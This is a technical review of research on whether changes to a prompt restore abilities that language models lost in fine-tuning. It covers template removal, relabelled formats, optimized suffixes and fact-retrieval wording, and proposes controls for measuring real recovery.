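Removing the template changes only the prompt; the fine-tuned weights stay the same. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured how much closer this brings a model's behaviour to that of its base version. He used eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with up to 9 billion weights, and asked them about themselves. A language model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or a claim to have feelings or experiences.

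| Kind of answer | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Disclaimers were 41 points more common in the tuned models with their templates than in the base models. Removing the template reduced this gap to 24 points. Claims to have feelings, however, were most common in tuned models without a template. A tuned model without its template can therefore behave in a way that is typical of neither a chatbot nor its base model.

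Maczan also averaged the models' internal states in each condition and drew a line from the base model's average to the average of the tuned model with its template. Without the template, the tuned model fell on average 38% of the way along this line, so by this rough measure it was closer to the base model than to itself with the template.

He then found a direction in the internal states of three models that was associated with disclaimers. When he added it to a tuned model without a template, disclaimers became at least as common as they were with the template. The earlier work on function vectors similarly restored part of a model's lost ability to do a task by adding a signal inside the model. In both cases, changing the model's internal states produced an effect that would otherwise have come from changing the prompt or training the model further.

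None of these results concern few-shot ability, and the effect of a template clearly varies between behaviours. Without its template, the 32K model recovered over 95% of its lost recall, while disclaimers moved only about 40% of the way back. If few-shot ability is more like disclaimers, plain text would recover only part of it, and the model might also do things that neither version would normally do.

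### When the template has to stay

People who use a chatbot through a company's website or API usually can't remove the template, because the company's software adds it. They can still supply examples as earlier turns and, where the company allows it, a response prefix. On the math problems, a prompt with the template, a response prefix and no example scored within four points of the plain-text prompt with one example in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen3-32B, it scored 14 points higher.

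A prefix fixes how the model's response starts, so it must not contain any of the answer. For the capitals prompt, "In capitals:" would be fair, because it names the format and the model still has to write the line. "WHAT IS" would raise accuracy further, but only by giving away part of the answer.

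## Can rewording or a few added words restore a lost task?

Some of the largest reported recoveries come from changing a label or adding a few words. The argument for conjugate prompting implies that rewording should help least, because most of the prompt still looks like the fine-tuning data. Nearly all of these recoveries involve prompts without worked examples, so they are evidence about lost tasks in general rather than few-shot ability.

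### Pseudo forgetting

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned five models, from Qwen2-0.5B to Llama2-13B, on 15 classification tasks one after another, with 1,000 training examples per task. The tasks included RTE and MNLI, in which the model judges how one sentence relates to another, and QQP, in which it judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The models learned to write an explanation as well as an answer. By the end of the sequence, scores on the earlier tasks had fallen from their best level by an average of 30.2 points for Mistral-7B and 13.5 points for Llama2-13B.

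Some of the errors looked like answers to a different task. When the correct answer to an MNLI-style question was "entailment", one model wrote "Health and Wellness", a category from a later task of sorting Yahoo questions by topic. Sun and colleagues call this pseudo forgetting, meaning that the model still has the ability but the original instruction no longer activates it.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* describes a similar idea with different evidence. It traces the damage to the first training steps on a new task and reports that freezing the model's bottom layers reduces it. According to Palit and colleagues' summary of the paper, brief training on a few old examples can undo this kind of forgetting. Sun and colleagues instead left the finished model's weights alone and changed its input.

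### Starting the explanation for the model

In the first test, the model was given the opening fraction k of a correct explanation as a response prefix and wrote the rest. Llama2-13B regained its earlier performance on RTE with k = 0.3 and on MNLI with k = 0.4.

An explanation may reveal the answer before it ends, so Sun and colleagues took 100 explanations for each task and asked GPT-4o whether the opening alone was enough to determine the answer. The table shows those results beside the share of an explanation that each model needed in order to recover on both tasks.

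| Share of the explanation supplied | MNLI openings that gave the answer away | RTE openings that gave the answer away | Model that recovered on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3% | none |
| 20% | 6% | 3% | none |
| 30% | 16% | 13% | none |
| 40% | 27% | 22% | Llama2-13B |
| 50% | 51% | 43% | Llama2-7B |
| 60% | 76% | 64% | Mistral-7B |

Qwen2-0.5B needed 80% of the explanation. Most of the openings that it and Mistral-7B needed contained the answer, so the test gives little evidence of what those two models had retained. The result for Llama2-13B is more interesting because about three-quarters of its openings did not contain the answer.

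Even those openings may have helped with the reasoning, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, wrote the explanations from prompts that already included the correct answer. An opening can hint at that answer without settling it, and GPT-4o was asked only about openings that settled it.

Sun and colleagues treat 20% of the explanation as the largest share that gives away almost nothing. With that much provided, the models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights had recovered only part of their lost performance. This fits pseudo forgetting, because an opening that mentions "the relationship between the two sentences" shows the model which task it is doing. But it also fits a model that has lost some of the skill and benefits from a good start. To decide between the two, they ran another test in which the model had to write the whole explanation itself.

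### Adding a meaningless suffix

For each task, they took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before it forgot the task and now answered wrongly. They then used an automatic search to find a string of tokens to add after each instruction. The strings meant nothing to a reader. The measure of success was

recovery rate = forgotten questions answered correctly with their suffixes / all forgotten questions tested

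The recovery rate was above 90% across the tasks. Mistral-7B recovered all of its MNLI questions and an average of 95.4% of its QQP questions. Luck alone can't explain this, because a model that merely went back to choosing at random among the permitted answers would get about a third of the MNLI questions and half of the QQP questions right.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models had kept the abilities. They argue that a meaningless suffix contains no information about the task, so the correct answer must come from the weights. But a string that is meaningless to a person can still carry information to a model. The soft prompt in the mT5 experiments didn't correspond to any words either, yet it was enough to teach the model RTE.

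The search for suffixes also used the answers indirectly. It fitted each suffix to a single question, with one of three targets: the correct answer, the first 20% of a correct explanation, or the first 20% of the explanation the model had written before forgetting. When the target was the answer, a success may show only that the search worked. The explanation targets make a better test because the model still has to finish the reasoning. Even so, the result shows only that some prompt works for each question, not that any one rewording works for the task, and a user who doesn't know the answer could not find the suffix.

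### How to tell a reminder from an answer

Fitting suffixes to wrong answers could test the conclusion. If the search could make a model answer "contradiction" as easily as "entailment" to the same question, then a 90% recovery rate would measure the power of the search. If wrong answers were much harder to produce, the model's own knowledge would have to explain part of the recovery.

Another test would be to reuse the suffixes on new questions. A suffix that restores a model's ability to do MNLI should help with other MNLI questions, but one that encodes a particular answer should help only when the new question has the same answer.

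Researchers could also run the same search on a model that was never taught the task, using questions it gets wrong. Sun and colleagues report none of these three checks.

Research on factual recall gives a good reason to want the last one. To estimate how many facts a model knows, researchers in that field search for prompts that retrieve as many as possible. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) developed a search that retrieved an additional 6.4% of the facts in a standard test, but asked whether such searches were learning facts from their own training data. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey, notes that optimized prompts can retrieve facts even from models with random weights. Those models have learned nothing, so the prompt must be supplying the answers, perhaps by favouring those that are common in the test.

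A comparison group makes such results much easier to interpret. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) let models reason before answering questions about facts they could not recall directly. Models built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts other tests indicated they had stored, and under 20% of those they apparently had not. Without the second figure, we couldn't tell how much of the first came from guessing or working out the answer.

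### Right answers with different explanations

Sun and colleagues provide some evidence against their own interpretation. They measured the word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the models' explanations and those the same models had written before forgetting.

| Explanation compared with the original one | MNLI | BoolQA | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model after forgetting | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
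| From the same model with a suffix | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| From a model that kept training on some old examples | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| A paraphrase of the original by GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The suffixes restored the correct answers but hardly changed how similar the explanations were to the old ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the models still tended to use words from the newer tasks. A sound explanation can use different words, but the paraphrases kept much more of the original wording than the explanations written with a suffix did. The suffixes often seem to have led the models to the correct label in a different way than before.

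They attribute pseudo forgetting to a weaker reliance on the instruction, which they measured by estimating how strongly the attention between the instruction and the explanation affected the model's predictions. The reliance was generally lower for wrong explanations than for correct ones, especially in the early layers. But an explanation about the wrong topic has less to draw from the instruction, so the error could also cause the lower reliance.

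The results from models that kept training on old examples are also weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues suggest. Mixing in some data from earlier tasks raised Mistral-7B's final average from 51.5% to 72.2%, which they count in favour of their hypothesis. But old data would also protect an ability that further training would otherwise erase, so the improvement doesn't show which kind of loss the data prevented.

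### Changing two labels

A fixed change of wording avoids most of these problems. In the MMLU and GSM8K experiment by Ren and colleagues, the two formats differed only in their labels, with "Question:" and "Answer:" in one and "Problem:" and "Result:" in the other.

The table gives the final MMLU results for the models that learned MMLU in one format and then GSM8K in the other. "Follows" is the percentage of replies that followed the instruction about the form of the answer.

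| Model | MMLU taught as | GSM8K trained as | Follows, Question/Answer | Follows, Problem/Result | Accuracy, Question/Answer | Accuracy, Problem/Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Problem/Result | Question/Answer | 90.1 | 99.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Problem/Result | Question/Answer | 70.9 | 99.3 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Problem/Result | Question/Answer | 71.7 | 96.1 | 58.7 | 68.9 |
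| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Question/Answer | Problem/Result | 100.0 | 93.1 | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Question/Answer | Problem/Result | 99.5 | 46.5 | 53.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Question/Answer | Problem/Result | 100.0 | 13.3 | 70.7 | 23.8 |

In the last row, changing two words in the prompt nearly triples the accuracy of a fine-tuned model. Before the GSM8K training, that model followed the instruction almost every time in both formats, and its accuracy differed between them by only 0.3 points. The training therefore suppressed the ability when the prompt used "Problem:" and "Result:", and using the other labels avoided this.

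The table doesn't show why these formats survived. In every row, the surviving format was unlike the GSM8K data, as the argument for conjugate prompting requires, but it was also the format in which the model had learned to answer MMLU questions. Perhaps a prompt has to resemble the earlier training data as well as differ from the fine-tuning data.

Ren and colleagues' other runs show that the GSM8K format does matter. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B on both tasks with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", it followed the MMLU instruction in that format only 44.8% of the time, compared with 99.5% when GSM8K used the other labels. Separating the two explanations would also require testing the model trained on both tasks in one format with prompts in the other.

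### When new labels make no difference

The experiment closest to that test uses instruction-tuned models, which already have tendencies from their earlier training. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned three of these models on GSM8K in each format and again measured how often they followed the MMLU instruction.

| Instruction-tuned model | GSM8K as Question/Answer: same labels in the test | GSM8K as Question/Answer: new labels | GSM8K as Problem/Result: same labels in the test | GSM8K as Problem/Result: new labels |
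|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.2 | 72.5 | 31.1 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.6 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 32.1 |

After training with "Question:" and "Answer:", switching to new labels did not help any of the three models. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B followed the instruction 76.9% of the time under "Problem:" and "Result:". Afterwards it almost never did, even though the GSM8K training data had not used those labels. After training with "Problem:" and "Result:", switching to the more common "Question:" and "Answer:" helped all three models, though none returned to its original level.

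Ren and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they fine-tuned the models on 50,000 examples from a larger math dataset. After ordinary training on this data, Qwen3-4B failed to follow the MMLU instruction 63.7% of the time with one pair of labels and 64.0% with the other. After training on a version that used "Problem:" and "Result:", it failed 94.9% of the time with those labels but only 31.5% with "Question:" and "Answer:". Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, while Qwen2.5-1.5B failed almost every time regardless of the labels.

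Fine-tuning on an unusual format seems to confine much of the damage to that format, whereas fine-tuning on an ordinary one lets it spread to others. This may be because models have learned to treat many layouts as variants of a question and answer, so a habit acquired in the standard layout carries over to the rest. This makes rewording less useful as a remedy, since most developers fine-tune their models on ordinary formats.

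In at least one case that new labels failed to fix, the model still had the ability. When the scoring program extracted the chosen letter from whatever the model wrote, Qwen3-4B's MMLU accuracy was 68.1% after the ordinary training on the larger dataset, compared with 69.4% before. The model had kept its knowledge but tended to write its answers as worked solutions.

### Facts that return in one wording only

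The wording of a prompt may have to be very exact to retrieve a newly learned fact, as Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. Their study tests knowledge recall, not few-shot learning. The prompts contain no examples, and the model only has to complete a fact from its training. They trained the small model Pythia-410M on the capitals of 1,000 imaginary countries, with every fact written as "The capital of X is Y".

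Before training on the new facts, one copy of the model had seen 1,000 other capitals only as statements, while a second copy had seen them in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and "Capital of A: B". Both copies then received the same training on the new facts. Jang and colleagues tested 300 of these facts in eight ways and counted how often each copy wrote the right capital.

| Prompt | Earlier facts as statements only | Earlier facts in five forms |
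|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The copy trained only on statements had learned nearly all the facts, but it scored zero when prompted with "- Capital of X:". Changing the colon to "is" raised its score to 94.8%. Four times as much training on the new facts left the score with the colon at zero, so the failure was not simply due to weak learning.

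The words just before the answer mattered most. Jang and colleagues tried 16 prompts that shared zero to four of their final words with the training sentence. The model recalled an average of 2% of the facts with one shared word, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage at the start of the prompt made almost no difference. Extra words well before the answer are therefore not enough to disturb or restore this kind of recall.

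Jang and colleagues also kept the failing list prompt but replaced the model's final internal state with the one from "The capital of X is", which raised recall from zero to 96.3%. A state from a sentence about a different country raised it to 95.1%, and one from a sentence about a currency raised it to 94.6%. A random state of the same size restored nothing. The different-country and currency states cannot have contained the right capital, so this experiment includes the kind of reuse that the suffix experiment lacks.

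The change that worked here brings the prompt closer to the fine-tuning data, whereas conjugate prompting moves it further away. Both results make sense if a prompt works best when it resembles the text from which the model learned the relevant skill or fact. Models learn few-shot ability in pretraining, but this one learned the imaginary capitals in fine-tuning. The results from Ren and colleagues also fit this explanation, since their base models did best in the format in which they had learned to answer MMLU questions.

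A completion-style prompt, which often ends in a label and a colon, may therefore restore an ability from pretraining but block facts that the model learned as full sentences in fine-tuning. A little variety in the training data reduces the problem. When Jang and colleagues wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms, recall of the other facts after "- Capital of X:" rose from zero to 38.1%. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) applies the same idea to exam questions by training models on multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of each one.

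These experiments used small models and invented facts, and the effect was weaker in a model with more pretraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B recalled 60.3% of the facts after "- Capital of X:" without earlier practice in other forms. Jang and colleagues expect that larger models and instruction tuning may change the size of the effect.

### Ordinary paraphrase

Nobody seems to have published the most obvious test, which is to paraphrase few-shot prompts for both a fine-tuned model and its base model. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) comes closest. It measures how much a model's performance varies across a fixed set of paraphrased instructions, before and after fine-tuning on a task. That variation alone doesn't show whether a paraphrase restores a lost task, because a model whose scores vary little might be doing well with every wording or badly with every wording.

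Any such test would have to allow for how much prompts affect models that have lost no ability. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between few-shot examples can shift accuracy by 30 points, and cites earlier work in which formatting changed it by up to 76 points. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covers 120 tasks and five models, and finds that some kinds of paraphrase, such as changing the forms of words, bring significant gains in many models. *Give Me the Facts!* suggests that a paraphrase may retrieve more facts because it is closer to the pretraining text. A rewording that raises a fine-tuned model's accuracy by 10 points may therefore not be restoring anything lost in fine-tuning.

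Ren and colleagues' results hold up fairly well against this variation. The gap of almost 87 points in how often Qwen3-4B followed the instruction is larger than most reported effects of formatting. The smaller gaps are better compared with those in the same models before the GSM8K training, when the two formats differed by less than 0.2 points.

Before fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the instruction 75.3% of the time with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" and 96.1% of the time with "Problem:" and "Result:", a difference of about 21 points. After training with "Problem:" and "Result:", it followed the instruction more often with "Question:" and "Answer:", by a similar margin. This reversal is hard to explain by a general preference for one prompt.

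Added words need particular care if they describe the task. Suppose we add "Write the last line in capitals too" to the earlier capitals prompt. A model that follows this instruction will give the right answer, but it could do so without any examples, so its few-shot ability might still be missing. The line suggested earlier, which asks the model to treat the final question like the sentences above it, is a fairer test because the model still has to work out the task from the examples.

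## How can real recovery be told from an easier prompt or a scoring error?

A new prompt can raise a fine-tuned model's score without restoring any lost ability. It may state the task more clearly, which would help any model, or it may lead the model to write its answers in a form the scoring program can read. To rule out the first possibility, researchers need to give both prompts to the base model as well.

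### Four measurements

Let B be the base model's accuracy and F the fine-tuned model's. If x is the original prompt and Tx the transformed one, there are four scores to measure: B(x), B(Tx), F(x) and F(Tx). They should all use the same questions, scoring rule and limit on the length of the answer. Two formulas then summarize the result:

share recovered = [F(Tx) − F(x)] / [B(x) − F(x)]

gain specific to fine-tuning = [F(Tx) − F(x)] − [B(Tx) − B(x)]

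Here are two invented cases that differ only in how well the base model does with the new prompt:

| | B(x) | B(Tx) | F(x) | F(Tx) | Share recovered | Specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 80 | 82 | 50 | 70 | 67% | 18 points |
| Case 2 | 80 | 97 | 50 | 70 | 67% | 3 points |

In both cases the fine-tuned model regains 20 of the 30 points it had lost. But in case 2 the new prompt also adds 17 points to the base model's score, so it is a better prompt for both models, and the fine-tuned model is still 27 points behind the base model.

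Some prompts lower the performance of both base and fine-tuned models. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that replacing the descriptive labels on the parts of a problem with generic ones did this to base and instruction-tuned models. A researcher who tested only the tuned models might have attributed the drop to tuning.

The specific gain can also mislead. If a bad translation lowers the base model from 80 to 60 and leaves the fine-tuned model at 50, the specific gain is 20 points, although the fine-tuned model has not improved. Something similar affects one of Ren and colleagues' results. New labels helped the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B follow an instruction after it was trained on mathematics, but made it worse at following the instruction before that training. The share recovered is 33% and the specific gain is 42 points, but about half of that gain comes from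 the starting model doing worse with the new labels.

Both formulas are also reliable only on tasks where fine-tuning lowered the score by much more than chance variation and the base model scores well below 100%. If fine-tuning lowered the score by only 2 points, a chance rise of 1 point counts as 50% recovery. If the base model scores 97%, a better prompt can add at most 3 points to its score but might add 20 to the fine-tuned model's, which would look like recovery.

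A reported recovery rate is sometimes the fine-tuned model's score as a percentage of the base model's, rather than the share of lost performance that was regained. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a small network to fine-tuned models and brought them to 93.4% of the base models' average score on general tests. By that measure, the fine-tuned model in case 1 would reach 87.5% with the new prompt, but it would already have been at 62.5% with the old one.

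### Accuracy can return without the few-shot gain

The same formulas work for few-shot gain, with the difference that examples make in place of accuracy. This doubles the number of measurements to eight, because each model needs each prompt with and without examples. Continuing case 1 with more invented numbers:

| | Without examples | With examples | Few-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, original prompt | 50 | 80 | 30 |
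| Base model, new prompt | 52 | 82 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned model, original prompt | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned model, new prompt, first possibility | 46 | 70 | 24 |
| Fine-tuned model, new prompt, second possibility | 65 | 70 | 5 |

Accuracy with examples is 70% in both of the last two rows. In the first, the model has regained 19 of the 25 points of few-shot gain it lost, or 76%. In the second, the new prompt helps just as much when it contains no examples, so the model has recovered some ability to do the task but no ability to learn it from examples.

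### Changing the labels in the examples

Even when the few-shot gain returns, the model may be using the examples only as a list of permitted answers. Researchers can test this by randomly shuffling the labels in the prompt, such as "positive" and "negative" on film reviews, while still scoring the model against the correct answers. A model that uses the examples only as a list should score about the same as before, while one that learns from the pairing of reviews and labels should score lower.

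Researchers can also swap every label and count the swapped answers as correct. A model that relies on what it already knows about reviews will get most of them wrong. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes swapping, which should make the model adopt a new meaning for the labels, from shuffling, after which it should keep to their ordinary meaning.

For a task without labels, one can change the pattern instead. In the capitals prompt, the three copies could be in quotation marks rather than capital letters. A model that follows the examples would then put the question about France in quotation marks.

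If a transformed prompt restores few-shot ability, both accuracy and the effect of the example labels should recover. Swapping the labels lowered the score of He and Hu's base model by 30.6 points. If the same swap lowered a fine-tuned model's score by 5 points with the original prompt and 25 with the transformed one, the transformed prompt would have made the model use the examples again. If the swap lowered the score by 5 points with both prompts, any rise in accuracy must have come mostly from something else.

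The base model has to be tested with swapped labels too, because if it also fails, the fine-tuned model's failure doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning removed an ability. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small language models cannot flip their labels, but every model in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, including some with little more than a billion weights, learned swapped labels on at least some tasks. Fine-tuning can even help with swapped labels. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models without fine-tuning did very poorly when "yes" and "no" were swapped, while models fine-tuned on the task with examples in their prompts did much better.

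The mix of labels in the examples matters as well. If four of five examples are labelled "positive", the model may answer "positive" more often, which would raise its accuracy on any test set where most reviews are favourable. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) guards against this by balancing the labels wherever possible. It also repeats each test with ten different sets of examples, which shows how much the result depends on which examples are chosen.

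### Answers that are cut off

Even a careful comparison fails if the scoring treats the two prompts differently. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, found a clear example while checking an earlier claim that irrelevant documents help a model answer questions. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question and a document containing the answer, sometimes with 14 random documents added. They counted an output as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The original study had stopped every output after 15 tokens and used no chat template, so the team changed these two settings one after the other.

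| Documents in the prompt | No template, 15 tokens | Template, 15 tokens | Template, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one with the answer | 14.62% | 67.53% | 77.74% |
| The same one and 14 random ones | 67.93% | 35.15% | 80.77% |

With 14 random documents, the template seems to lower accuracy by almost 33 points, but 73.6% of the wrong answers in the middle column were cut off before the end. When Mazuryk and colleagues allowed 100 tokens, accuracy with the template rose above the score without it. Someone who saw only the first two columns could wrongly report that removing the template restores a suppressed ability.

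The table doesn't give accuracy without the template at 100 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the template helps or harms once the model has enough tokens to answer. The prompts also contained no worked examples.

The template's very large apparent benefit with only one document is also misleading. Without the template, about three-quarters of the outputs contained a blank line to fill in, followed by words that echoed the instruction, such as "extract max 5 tokens". The model had continued the prompt as if it were a form.

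A longer output limit doesn't fix every error. With one document and the template, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 9.10% at 15 tokens and 54.67% at 100. That was still below the 60.91% it scored at 15 tokens without the template. The instruction told the model to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and about half of its wrong outputs at 100 tokens included that code, even though the document contained the answer. With a new instruction that left out the code and the request for a very short answer, it scored 81.31%.

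Generous scoring can also create false recoveries. If an output counts as correct whenever it contains the right answer, a model that names five cities has five chances to be right. A prompt that makes answers longer can then raise the score without making the model any better at the task.

### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on short answers to questions about engineering or biomedical research. The models' scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that require a written answer. But their MMLU scores, which the researchers calculated by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, never changed by more than three points.

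One of the four written tests was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems whose prompts included three worked solutions. The table adds up the results for all three models and both subjects, before and after fine-tuning.

| | Correct | Wrong | Unreadable | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,154 | 370 | 96 | 71% | 76% |
| After | 571 | 328 | 721 | 35% | 64% |

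After fine-tuning, the program could not extract a result from 45% of answers, up from 6%. Excluding those answers shrinks the accuracy loss from 36 points to 12, but the true loss may differ because the models may have written readable answers mainly to the easier problems. If every unreadable answer after fine-tuning had contained the right result, accuracy would have been 80%, higher than before fine-tuning, so the counts alone don't establish that the models got worse at reasoning.

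Still, the 721 answers should not all be counted as scoring errors. The typical answer shrank from 122 words to 54, and a model that skips its working may well get more problems wrong. The prompt also included three worked solutions, and a model that ignores their layout is failing to follow its examples, much like one that answers "Paris" to the capitals prompt. The MMLU prompts contained five examples, so the model kept its accuracy with examples when it only had to choose an option. Shi and colleagues do not report scores without examples, so the few-shot gain is unknown.

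*CapTrack* (2026), a set of tests for forgetting, separately measures what a model can do, what it does by default, and whether it keeps to a required format. A prompt transformation might restore any one of these without the others. Scoring by probability mostly reflects what the model can do and can miss a complete failure to write usable answers, while strict scoring of written answers mixes all three. The safest approach is to use both, read a sample of the rejected answers, and report how many answers were unreadable in each of the four measurements.

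### Counting question by question

Average scores can hide which questions a model has lost. In case 1, the base model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the fine-tuned model gets 50 of those 80. Suppose that with the new prompt, the fine-tuned model gets the same 50 right, plus the 20 that the base model got wrong. The share recovered is still 67%, but the model still gets all 30 lost questions wrong.

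Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, avoid this problem by comparing the model's answers to each question before and after training. They count changes from right to wrong as forgetting, and count changes from wrong to right separately. The same approach can be applied to a change of prompt by counting the questions that the base model got right and the fine-tuned model got wrong with the original prompt but right with the new one.

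Guessing complicates the count in multiple-choice tests, since a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens:

forgetting expected from guessing = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

If questions have four options and accuracy falls from 80% before fine-tuning to 50% after, about 0.2 / 3 × 0.5, or 3 questions in 100, will look forgotten only because the model first guessed them correctly and later got them wrong. Subtracting this number from the observed forgetting corrects for guessing. The estimate assumes that a model guesses each option equally often, and that its guesses before and after training are unrelated. The first assumption fails if fine-tuning has made the model favor one option.

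Guessing matters more when counting recovered questions, because the new prompt gives the model a second try. If the model guessed on all 30 lost questions, it would get seven or eight right. Testing the fine-tuned model on a trivial variant of the original prompt would show how many lost questions it answers correctly without any real recovery.

Harmon and colleagues warn that when a question is counted as forgotten, its answer may only have become harder to elicit. They also had trouble reading some answers. Some models trained to reason about computer code gave the number instead of the option's letter when the options were numbers, and others put their answers inside Python code. The measured amount of forgetting in these models depended heavily on how the scoring program extracted the answer.

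They gave the base models worked examples to teach them the answer format but gave the tuned models none, so their method does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the prompt. This is reasonable for a survey of lost knowledge, but a test of prompt transformations needs to use the same prompts for both sets of models.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

Researchers often try many transformations and report the one that works best, so some of its advantage is luck. Suppose a fine-tuned model's true accuracy is 50% with each of 20 prompts. On 100 questions, each measured score will typically be off by about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. In case 1, that would count as recovering almost a third of the loss, even though no prompt helped. Prompts tested on the same questions tend to have similar errors, so the real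 bias is usually smaller, but it still grows with the number of prompts tried.

Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring recovery on a separate, held-out set prevents lucky results on the first set from inflating the measured recovery. A claim that a transformation works for tasks in general also requires holding out whole tasks.

Shi and colleagues took this precaution with a training method rather than a prompt. They tried four strengths for a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, and chose one using two of their six combinations of model and subject. In those two, the method beat the best competing method by 1.7 and 6.8 points on a score that subtracts forgetting from new learning. In the other four, which they call the fairer test, it won by 5.2 to 24.1 points, so the selection alone does not explain the advantage.

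A held-out set corrects for luck in choosing a prompt, but not for trying more prompts on one model than on the other. Some prompts really are better than others. Mazuryk and colleagues compared two instructions, one of which let the model say it was unsure, and found differences of 2 to 11 points across five models on the same questions. If researchers search through 20 prompts for the fine-tuned model, they should do the same for the base model, and also test the base model on the fine-tuned model's best prompt.

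The held-out set also has to be large, because the specific gain combines the errors of four scores. With 100 questions and independent errors, the 18-point gain in case 1 has a standard error of almost 9 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

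## When does no change of prompt bring the ability back?

If fine-tuning first suppresses an ability and later erases it, there should be a point after which changing the prompt no longer restores it. Luo and colleagues found that their bilingual model stopped writing French long before it stopped understanding it. To look for the cause, they used an artificial language whose rules they had written, so they could track what happened to each rule.

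### A grammar with half its rules removed

The language has 24 symbols, and each sequence is 16 tokens long. A program generates a sequence by starting with a single symbol and replacing every symbol with a pair of symbols, repeating this for four levels. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible pairs at each level, and the program picks one at random. The six pairs are synonyms, since they all stand for the same symbol one level up.

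Luo and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, on these sequences for a million steps. They then removed three of the six pairs for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences that the remaining rules could produce. Just as English-only data leave out French, the new data left out part of what the model had been trained on and added nothing unfamiliar.

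During fine-tuning, the share of removed pairs in the model's output fell from a half to nearly zero, first for pairs of neighbouring tokens and last for the pair at the top of the structure. The time this took at level ℓ grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of pairs kept for each symbol. With three pairs kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

In a second probe, Luo and colleagues took a sequence written with kept pairs, swapped one pair for a removed synonym, and compared the model's internal states just before the last token. The swap doesn't change what should come next, so a model that still treats the two pairs as synonyms should be in almost the same state either way. After the model had stopped writing the removed pairs, the similarity stayed close to its maximum and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps.

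The third probe tested whether the model could use removed pairs that appeared in the text. Most of the sequence contained removed pairs, but the correct last token followed from kept pairs. The model predicted this token almost as well as possible until its internal states began to change, then got worse at it.

This last probe is the closest to few-shot learning with a transformed prompt, where a model must use examples written in a form that did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

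### Why the second stage takes longer

Luo and colleagues explain the two stages by how the training algorithm moves the weights. The algorithm, Adam, keeps each step to roughly the same size, which the learning rate η sets. If successive steps push a weight in the same direction, the distances add up. If the directions vary at random, the steps partly cancel:

steady push: distance ≈ η × t, so t ≈ distance / η

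random movement: distance ≈ η × √t, so t ≈ (distance / η)²

Here t is the number of steps. At three times the learning rate, a steady push should therefore take a third as many steps, and random movement a ninth as many. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates over a tenfold range. The time until the model stopped writing the removed pairs changed as expected for a steady push, while the time until its internal states deteriorated changed as expected for random movement.

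At least in this small model, tripling the learning rate and training for a third as many steps therefore suppresses the ability about as much but brings it closer to being erased.

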